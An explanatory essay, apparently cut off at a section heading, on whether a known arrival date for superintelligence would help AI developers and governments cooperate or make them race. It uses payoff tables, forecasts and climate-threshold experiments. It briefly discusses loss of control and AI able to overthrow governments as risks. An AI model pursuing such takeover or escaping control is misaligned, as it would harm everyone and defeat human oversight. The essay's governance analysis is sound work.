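# Would a known date for superintelligence help AI developers and governments cooperate, or make them race?

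## What would it mean to know when superintelligence will arrive?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to. Its arrival date is when the first company or state project succeeds, and forecasters have argued about that date for years. If these developers and their governments all knew the date, would they find it easier to agree on how to proceed, or would each try harder to get there first?

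People who expect a known date to help argue that parties often fail to agree because they understand the stakes differently. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, or sixty years off, has no reason to give anything up for a treaty about it. If the date were known, everyone could see the gains and the danger, so disagreement about the payoffs would no longer block a deal. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) follows similar reasoning. Published by members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, it concludes that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, then urges an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The subtitle of a podcast debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), makes the same point in the negative: "If we pause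 now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

The opposing argument is that a known date would intensify the race. A company board or a finance ministry can put off spending while the date is vague. Once the date is two years away, and coming second by three months might matter permanently, each has its strongest reason yet to spend more, test less, or steal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways a campaign for a pause could backfire, including by drawing attention to the technology's strategic importance and so sharpening competition between states. An announced date would presumably do that more directly. The post by Lifland and colleagues calling for the pause is itself an example. It warns that China could probably steal the training recipe for an automated researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself, and governments can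 learn from that warning what to steal as well as what to protect.

### Two games that differ by one number

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either pace or race. Pacing means developing capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up, while racing means developing them as fast as possible whatever the risk. A's payoff comes first in each cell below. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for most of what follows.

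The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. So A does better by racing either way, and so does B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get if both paced. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Talking beforehand changes the outcome only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as inspections and penalties.

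The second is a coordination game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a developer that paces now yields 3, which is worse than the 4 from pacing alongside it. Mutual pacing has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still one too, because a developer that paces alone gets nothing, so everything turns on what each expects of the other. With these numbers A should pace only if it puts the chance that B will pace above two in three. (If that chance is *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and the first exceeds the second when *p* > 2/3.)

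The two games differ only in the payoff a developer gets by racing while the other holds back. The hopeful side thinks this payoff is closer to 3, because a superintelligence built in haste could well ruin its builder along with everyone else, and thinks developers race because they don't yet understand this. The other side thinks the payoff is 5 and that seeing the situation more clearly would only confirm it. The date is not in either payoff table, so for two developers who make this choice once, learning it would change nothing unless it also changed their minds about the danger or about each other.

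### What there is to know, and who knows it

"If everyone knew" could refer to four different things. The first is the date, which determines when the payoffs arrive. The second is the danger, which determines the size of the payoffs and therefore which of the two games the developers are in; experimenters have separately tested how knowing a danger threshold precisely affects cooperation. The third is who is ahead. The tables treat A and B as equals, but a developer with a long lead has time for precautions that a developer level with its rival does not. Bostrom describes a front-runner "burning" some of its lead on extra precautions, a pause that ends by itself when a competitor catches up, and adds that at present it is unclear who leads and that any lead amounts to a few months. The fourth is what rivals are doing now, from which A can work out which column of the table it is in. A developer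 could know any one of these without knowing the rest. For example, it might know that superintelligence will arrive in March 2029 but not whether it will be safe or whose it will be.

How widely the date is known also matters. Private knowledge is held by one party, while public knowledge is available to everyone. With common knowledge, which is stronger still, everyone knows the date, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on.

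In the second game, cooperation can fail when knowledge is private rather than common. Suppose A and B have each privately concluded that racing alone is worth only 3. Each would pace if it were confident that the other would too. But A gives only even odds that B has reached the same conclusion, and assumes that B will otherwise race. A needs odds of two in three to pace, so it races. B reasons the same way and also races. Each gets 2, although both knew enough to get 4 by pacing.

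Evidence about when superintelligence will arrive tends to be only partly shared, as a recent case shows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent months investigating how far Anthropic's AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a public version of the findings came out in November 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from this version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and noted that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Cotra has colleagues at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Some of the evidence therefore remains private, and nobody outside can say with much confidence whether a rival developer in another country has read the public part, believes it, or expects its competitors to believe it.

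Common knowledge does not by itself favour cooperation either. If everyone knows the date and knows that everyone plans to race, racing is the best reply in both games.

### Fixed dates and dates that move

A fixed arrival date for superintelligence would be one that no developer's effort could move. The date of an eclipse is fixed in this way, so people who want to watch one know exactly how long they have to prepare. An effort-dependent date would come sooner if developers spent more and later if they held back.

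A date for superintelligence is a true deadline only if it stays fixed however people respond to it. Safety researchers could then plan backward from that date. Rivals could still race to be first on that day, but they could not shorten the time left for everyone.

The dates that people actually forecast depend partly on what developers and governments choose to do. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the November forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise says that timelines lengthen if the labs or governments act together to limit the pace. Bostrom attributes the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across the board) largely to its inherent technical difficulty and to investment choices that competition currently drives.

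Suppose superintelligence takes 24 months of work at racing speed, pacing halves the speed, and developers A and B start level. If both race, it arrives in 24 months. If both pace, it arrives in 48. If A paces and B races, B still reaches it in 24 months. The fastest developer sets the date, so A's restraint alone does not delay arrival in this example. To know the true date, a forecaster would have to know whether A and B will cooperate, including how they will react to the forecast, and so would already know whether the forecast helps. Developers could realistically learn only a schedule with one date for each level of effort, which is much less like a deadline. A forecast of "2027 if nobody slows down, 2029 if everyone does" can serve as an argument for slowing down, but it also shows a developer who wants to win what a rival can achieve by not slowing down.

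### The present spread of forecasts

Nobody has anything close to a known date of either kind. In the AI Futures Project's November update, every author expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65%. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times), with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Projecting this forward with their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure for November, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman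 researcher, while extending the trend in staff reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028.

The same group's record over the year is a fair measure of how firm such dates are. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of new evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer for November. They deserve credit for publishing and correcting their forecasts, but a government that had based a treaty timetable on the August numbers would have had to redraw it within three months.

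Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI on a roughly fixed stock of computing power, with each generation using the same chips far more efficiently than the last, for long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too thin to put much weight on. Patel called the gap between the two probabilities not huge, which is true for deciding whether to worry, but for setting a date it amounts to more than a decade.

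Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, as Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026).

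Some of this spread comes from people forecasting different things. The institute's panel had to picture AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, which is a different event from a superhuman researcher inside one company. Mowshowitz separates half a dozen events that a "timeline" might refer to, including the first system with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, the invention could come long before most people feel its effects. A treaty that refers to "the arrival of superintelligence" would need to define which of these events counts.

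### Would more evidence pin it down?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive should, for now, span a very wide range. He gives two reasons in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from earlier in 2026. First, well-informed people continue to disagree, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that they judge the question better than most of these peers. Second, the experts' own ranges are wide when they spell them out. Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, then had 2028 as the single most likely year for AI at the level of top experts, 2030 as the median, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. Ord suggests that a sensible official who heard all this would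 conclude that it could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

The November revisions have made Kokotajlo's numbers out of date, but the argument mostly still holds, since Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree by a wide margin. A better objection is that the experts should not all be treated as peers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. If the errors run so consistently one way, readers should give more weight to the people who have done better, which would shift Ord's range towards earlier years but would not narrow it to a date. Todd's rule of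 thumb for company leaders is that whatever they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months, which is a wide margin for such a short forecast.

People can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of Leo Szilard. He was the first physicist to foresee nuclear chain reactions, and in 1939 he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. The date was effort-dependent in the sense above, since it depended largely on things that had not happened yet, including the American government's decision about how much to spend. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that in 2021 users of the forecasting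 site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. The estimate moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 a year after that. They think there is a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to do anything, and Ord also expects the uncertainty to last until events are upon us. If they are right, developers and governments that wait for a clear date before cooperating will probably wait too long.

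AI itself might change this. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that automated forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody knows how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The first kind Alexander lists is the conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one event is if another happens. Predicting an arrival date that depends on effort requires a forecast of this kind.

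### What delay is worth, and to whom

Even if everybody knew when superintelligence would arrive, they would still have to agree on whether they wanted it to arrive later. Bostrom's paper on timing shows how much people's answers depend on whose interests they count, even when they accept the same facts.

Bostrom considers only people alive today, who have on average about 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With a safe superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it beats never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If life expectancy after launch is 60 years instead, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*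 puts the highest acceptable risk at 33.3%.

The more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

where *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting lowers the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. With a starting risk of 20% it is about eight months.

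Those results are for the average person. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. With the same 50% risk and rate of safety progress, the formula gives a best wait of about four months for a person with ten years left to live and nearly 13 years for a person with sixty. They would disagree about when to launch even though neither has made a mistake or lacks information. The best wait also depends on how much a person values the future. At a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, a person who values all future years equally should launch at once, while one who discounts them at 3% a year should wait 29 years.

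Anyone who also counts future generations may reach a different answer. Bostrom sets that view aside in this paper, but notes his earlier result that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of human extinction. He also allows that some people may want superintelligence sooner for glory, profit or influence, and those who run the projects may well be among them.

This calls into question the assumption in both payoff tables that the two developers prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. In Bostrom's basic model, a starting risk of 1% makes immediate launch the best choice at nearly every rate of safety progress. A developer who believed that would rank the outcomes differently, and would see no dilemma and no reason to negotiate, no matter how precisely it knew the date.

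Bostrom prefers to move fast until AGI-capable systems exist and then pause briefly before full deployment, for months or perhaps a few years, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the real system to study. An agreement to do this would depend less on forecasting the year than on recognising when to pause, and on each side being able to check that the other had stopped. In Bostrom's last model, safety tests also guide the decision, so developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A developer following this policy could not name its launch date in advance, because the date would depend on the results of future tests.

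## Can a known danger point turn rivals into partners?

The hopeful view has its best experimental support in cases where people know the danger threshold, which is the level of capability, or of any shared harm, beyond which disaster becomes possible or certain. The economist Scott Barrett, who worked out the theory for climate change, argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that when avoiding a known threshold is worth enough to every country, "nature herself enforces an agreement". A country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself, so nobody else has to punish it. In the two payoff tables, a known threshold lowers what a party gets by racing while the other holds back, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

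### The poker-chip game

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this on 400 students, in groups of ten, for *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each student had €11 to keep or spend on poker chips for a common pool. They could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the ten players, whoever had contributed it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody would go home in debt.

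Before choosing, every player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. The whole group saw these announcements, which were not binding. Then all ten players chose at the same time, and they played for real only once.

The experiment had four versions, with ten groups in each. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, and the size of the loss was either known or uncertain. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster. When it was uncertain, disaster was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Uncertainty about the loss did no harm. With the threshold known to be 150, eight of ten groups avoided disaster when the loss was known, and all ten did when it was uncertain.

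It makes sense that uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't hurt cooperation, because a player deciding whether to buy a chip weighs its price against the average loss, and that average can stay the same even when the possible losses vary widely. For AI, this suggests that developers could cooperate even if they were quite unsure how bad a disaster would be, so long as they expected it to be bad and knew what would trigger it.

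### What one chip is worth

If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and everyone gives 15, no player gains by holding back. Each player starts with €11, and giving ten cheap chips and five expensive ones costs €6. The pool pays each player €7.50, so each ends with €12.50. A player who gives nothing keeps the €11 and collects €6.75 from the others' 135 chips, but the pool then misses the threshold, and the €15 loss leaves that player with €2.75. Holding back one expensive chip is even worse, because it saves only €1 and triggers the same loss.

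It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. If the other nine give nothing, one player with twenty chips can't come close to 150 and has no reason to contribute, although everyone then ends up €4 worse off. This is therefore the coordination game from the previous section with ten players, and pledges can help because each player needs only to trust that the others will contribute.

If the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip after the 100th lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The player who gives that chip gains 15 cents from the lower risk (1% of €15) and the usual 5 cents from the pool, or 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. All ten players together gain €2, so the group does best if every chip goes in, but each player does better by keeping the €1 chips. If everyone gives all twenty chips, each ends with €10. A player who keeps the ten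 expensive ones while the rest give everything can expect €18. The players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, which a pledge does not change.

### How exact the threshold has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, went looking for the width at which cooperation gives way. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip inside the range cuts the buyer's expected loss by 15/*w* euros. Buying an expensive chip pays when

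15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1, which means *w* ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8

With a range of 145 to 155, a €1 chip returns €1.55 to its buyer. With a range of 140 to 160, it returns 80 cents. Widening the range by five chips at each end should therefore be enough to turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. The study added three new ranges to two of the versions from 2012, whose groups supply the first and last rows here:

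| Threshold (chips) | Average target proposed | Average given by the group | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 158 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 161 | 117 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 163 | 113 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 166 | 77 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

The results change sharply between the second and third rows, as the formula predicts. In the second row, the six groups that did not guarantee their escape still had a 30 to 80% chance of it. In the third row, the most generous group contributed 139 chips, one too few to have any chance of escaping.

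As the range widened, players proposed more and gave less. In a questionnaire afterwards, players with a narrow range mostly said they had proposed what was best for the group and pledged what they meant to give. Those with a wide range mostly said they had been trying to get the others to contribute. If governments behave at all like this, and nobody knows where the danger begins, an ambitious joint declaration about AI is poor evidence of restraint.

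The figure of 15.8 chips depends on how large the loss is relative to the cost of one more unit of restraint. Had the loss been €95 instead of €15, the formula would allow a range 100 chips wide, and even the 100-to-200 game would have had a safe equilibrium. This supports the hopeful view, because if disaster means the death of everyone, including the builders, the loss is enormous compared with what they would give up by pausing, and fairly rough knowledge of the threshold might be enough. But this helps only if the builders believe the loss is that large and don't expect an equally enormous gain from winning.

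### A warning that arrives halfway

Outside the laboratory, a threshold is likely to become clear late, after the parties have settled into habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) designed a game to study this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played in groups of six. Each started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. After every round, all six saw what each had given. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had kept. As in the poker-chip game, players made proposals and non-binding pledges, once at the start and again before round six.

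Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Just before the second set of pledges, twenty of these thirty received an unexpected warning. It narrowed the range to $84–$156 for ten groups and to $108–$132 for the other ten.

| What the group knew | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% | 90% |
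| $0–240 throughout | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | 70% | 61% |

In the last five rounds, groups that received the narrow warning gave significantly more than groups that received no warning. The improvement in their chance of escape, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant, and with only ten groups on each side it may not be real. The wide warning barely raised average contributions, from $101 to $109, and slightly lowered the chance of escape because it ruled out the low thresholds that might have spared a group that gave little.

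The groups with the narrow warning also aimed too low. They gave $124 on average, a little above the middle of the range. Only two groups in ten gave the $132 that would have removed all the risk, which required $22 a player, compared with $20 for the midpoint. Similarly, a developer told that control of its models probably fails at around a certain level of capability might stop near that estimate rather than safely below it, leaving close to even odds that it has gone too far.

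### When nobody knows the odds

In all of these games the players knew how likely each threshold was, but nobody knows this about AI. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) withheld the odds from some of their 300 students, who played a ten-round game much like the Australian one. All ten groups that knew the threshold was €120 reached it. In each of two versions where the threshold could lie anywhere from €0 to €240 with known odds, two groups in ten gave at least €120. Values near the middle were more likely in one of these versions, and every value was equally likely in the other. In two further versions the students did not know the odds, and one group in ten gave that much in one version and none did in the other.

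The first round mattered more when the threshold was vaguer. One group that didn't know the odds contributed €6 in the first round and only €26 in total. Another group that also didn't know the odds began with €14 and reached €118. Groups that shared the burden evenly also gave more when all possible thresholds were equally likely or the odds were unknown. When the threshold was certain, groups that started slowly caught up. So if the danger threshold for AI stays vague, the leading developers' early actions may matter a lot, because the others will follow their example.

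In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) compared giving people a rough range for a threshold with warning them only that one exists. The 90 groups of four, each drawing on a shared resource, cooperated about equally well either way. This fits the Australian result for the wide warning. Halving the uncertainty about a threshold may achieve nothing if the remaining range is still too wide.

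In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast play a fishing game in groups of four, with talking allowed. In some groups a climate event might strike, after which the fish would recover far more slowly if the stock fell below 28. The fishers in these groups caught less, and cooperation held up even when they did not know the odds of the event. The threshold stayed at 28 fish, so the only uncertainty was whether crossing it would do damage. The experiment therefore can't support the conclusion by Rocha and colleagues that communicating uncertainty matters more for policy than estimating precisely where tipping points lie. Its results are consistent with those of Barrett and Dannenberg, who had already found that uncertainty about the damage did not harm cooperation.

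Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, raises a deeper theoretical objection, that the models in which an unknown threshold ruins cooperation are static, whereas real parties can observe their current situation. If the current level of use has caused no disaster, they know it is safe. Going further shows them only whether the new level is also safe, not how close the threshold is. In Diekert's model, rivals who value what they already have highly enough can all stay at their current level, without an agreement or any idea where the threshold is. If they value it less, they increase their use once, by more than would be best for them jointly, and go no further if they survive.

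For AI, the known safe level would be the models already in use. Whether people would stay at that level depends on how much better they expect superintelligence to be. Under Bostrom's assumptions for people alive today, the gain is more than a thousand extra years of life. Someone who accepts those assumptions will not value current models enough to stop there.

### Knowing when instead of how much

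*Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test of the effect of a known date, rather than a known danger point. In Brussels, 41 groups of six had to collect 120 units of experimental money, with a 90% chance of losing their savings if they failed. Every group knew the target, but only twelve knew exactly when the game would end, which was after round ten. The rest knew that the game would last ten rounds on average, but it could end at any point from round eight for 14 groups and from round six for 15.

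Eight of the 12 groups with a known deadline succeeded, compared with 9 of 14 and 7 of 15 in the two sets of groups without one. The differences were not significant. A fall from 67% to 47% would matter if it were real, but 41 groups are too few to tell. Hiding the threshold had a larger effect. In the two ten-round games that tested this, at least 90% of groups gave the 120 when they knew it was the threshold, and at most 30% did when they didn't know.

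Hiding the deadline did make people contribute earlier. Successful groups with a known deadline reached the target, on average, only in the last round. Contributions also became less equal when the deadline was hidden. Among players in successful groups, 44% gave exactly their fair half when the deadline was known, compared with 19% when it was vaguest. In successful groups without a known deadline, players tended to give more after the others had given more.

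A known deadline therefore brought a more even split and a later start. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, found the same delay in simulations, where players put off contributing for as long as the limit on each round's contribution allowed. Safety research probably has a similar limit, because a laboratory can't do ten years of it in the final month. A developer that knew the date would start in time if it understood this limit, but would use the date as a reason to wait if it overestimated how fast it could catch up.

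Groups can fail even when they know both the target and the deadline. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts that in the first experiment of this type, by Milinski and colleagues, only about half the groups succeeded when failure carried a 90% chance of loss. Neither those players nor the players in Brussels could make proposals or pledges. The groups that succeeded 80 to 100% of the time with a known threshold could, which probably explains much of the difference.

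### From poker chips to superintelligence

Some differences between these games and the race to superintelligence hardly matter. The instructions for the poker-chip game never mentioned the climate, so attitudes to global warming can't explain the results. The sums were small, but the incentives depend on the ratios between them, so multiplying every amount by a billion wouldn't change the incentives.

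The experiments that showed a large benefit all fixed the location of the danger point, whereas a known date would fix only when superintelligence arrives. For this question, that is the most important difference. A government that knew the date would still not know at what level of capability developers lose control of their systems, or whether the next training run would reach it. The poker chip arithmetic works only if each player can tell that one more chip makes the difference. Chips are also easy to count, while there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is or how much safety work offsets the danger.

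The game has no prize for the winner. Adding one would favour racing, but how much depends on how exactly the threshold is known. If the threshold is known to be exactly 150, a deserter can earn at most €2.75, compared with €12.50 for cooperating. A prize would have to exceed €9.75 to tempt anyone to desert, and the winner would have to be able to keep it after the disaster. A monopoly on superintelligence would be worth nothing to a developer that had just lost control of it. If the threshold is known only to lie between 145 and 155, contributing a €1 chip returns €1.55, so a reward of 60 cents for each chip held back is enough to break cooperation. One missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only ten percentage points, so the deserter will probably avoid disaster and keep the reward. Formal models of AI races include such a prize, and many of their predictions depend on whether the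 winner can keep it.

Seeing what others contribute matters less when the threshold is known. In the poker-chip game, players couldn't see what others gave until it was too late to respond, but most groups with a known threshold still succeeded. In the longer games, players could watch one another each round, and this mattered most when the threshold or deadline was uncertain. AI developers face this uncertainty, and they can hide a training run or exaggerate their safety work, so secrecy does the most harm under current conditions.

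The chips that players contribute in the experiments add up, whereas a single AI developer can cross a danger threshold alone. This difference can both help and hinder cooperation. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a large emitter has reason to cut its emissions if it is confident that enough others will, because its own cut then prevents the catastrophe. A leading AI developer is always in that position, since its restraint is necessary whatever the others do. But the others can't make up for a developer that fails to stop. In the Magdeburg experiment that varied the odds, about a third of the groups that started well contained one player who gave nothing in the first round, and the rest covered the gap. By contrast, if five developers each independently have a 90% chance of stopping in time, the chance that all five stop is only 59%.

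Most of the laboratory players also started as equals. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an exception, an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. When the groups could not exchange pledges, the richer players went on giving much less. When they could, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and far more groups avoided disaster. A developer or country with a lead could presumably make a similar offer, and would have more to give than its rivals.

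Finally, the experimenters gave everyone the same information and used test questions to check that they understood it. AI developers, by contrast, disagree about where the danger threshold lies and whether there is one at all. The developer that places it furthest away will feel free to continue after the others have stopped, and a better estimate will restrain that developer only if it accepts the estimate. Where fear of the threshold is too weak, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that the parties add a penalty of their own, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. A penalty for AI would have to be large enough to stop a developer that sincerely believes it is far from the threshold.

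## Does a known final date make promises worthless?

A penalty deters a developer only if somebody will be able to impose it. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have an easy one, since each can stop cooperating as soon as the other breaks its word. Many agreements survive this way without a court to enforce them. But the threat works only if there is future cooperation to lose, and if everyone knows when the dealings will end, it may stop working long before then.

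### How the last round undoes the others

Suppose A and B choose between pacing and racing over and over, perhaps once a month, and each sees what the other did before choosing again. Every round has these payoffs:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

After each round there is a chance *q* of another. Both developers follow a simple rule, which is to pace until the other races and then race from then on. A developer that keeps the deal gets 3 a round for as long as the game lasts, which is 1/(1 − *q*) rounds on average. A developer that breaks it gets 5 straight away but only 1 in every later round. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

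3/(1 − *q*) ≥ 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≥ 1/2

If *q* is 3/4, keeping the deal is worth 12 and breaking it is worth 8. If *q* is 1/4, keeping it is worth 4 and breaking it about 5.3.

Now suppose both developers know that round ten is the last. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so both race in it, because racing earns more points whatever the other does. Both can predict this in round nine. Since nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Both therefore race from the start, and each ends up with 10 points instead of 30. Working out what to do now by reasoning back from the last move is called backward induction.

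In theory, cooperation can hold in a game with an uncertain end that lasts two rounds on average, but not in one that everyone knows will last exactly a thousand. Cooperation also fails if everyone knows only the latest possible end date. They will all race in the last round that could happen, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Forecasters don't agree on a latest possible date for superintelligence, so for now the argument has no firm starting point.

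The unraveling argument also requires the last round to be a prisoner's dilemma. Salmi (2024) points out in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* that backward induction removes the incentive to cooperate when a single round has only one equilibrium. A coordination game has two equilibria. If A and B both believe that racing at the end would probably ruin the winner too, they can both pace in the last round, and their cooperation doesn't unravel. Backward induction from a ruinous last step can sometimes even lead rivals to stop well before it. How a known date affects a promise therefore depends on what the parties think will happen on that date.

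### When superintelligence would be the last round

The arrival of superintelligence is the last round of a repeated game if the winner no longer has to fear retaliation, even though life may go on afterward. A developer that nobody can sanction, sue or defeat loses nothing by having broken its promises the month before. Its rivals know this in advance, so they have less reason to keep their own.

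Superintelligence might instead leave its builder vulnerable to retaliation. Several developers might reach it within a few months of one another, and each might still depend on other countries for chips and on its own government for permission to operate. The arrival would then be one more round with higher stakes. In the game above, a developer that breaks a promise loses 2 points in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If the chance of each further round after the arrival is 90%, the developer expects nine more rounds and stands to lose 18 points. That would deter it from breaking the agreement for an extra 10 points, but not for an extra 100. Continued dealings therefore protect the agreement only if a developer would lose more in later rounds than it would gain by coming first.

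This probably makes companies easier to hold to a promise than states, because a company that cheats another may still have to answer to its own government. A government that wins the race might not have to answer to anyone.

The last round in which others can respond to a broken promise also comes before superintelligence arrives. If they need three months to notice a breach and respond, a developer that starts cheating less than three months before the date will face no response in time. When the date depends on effort, cheating also shortens the time left for a response. For example, the two developers could build superintelligence in 24 months by racing or 48 by pacing. If they pace for a year and A then starts to race, superintelligence arrives 18 months after that instead of 36.

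### What people do when they know the end

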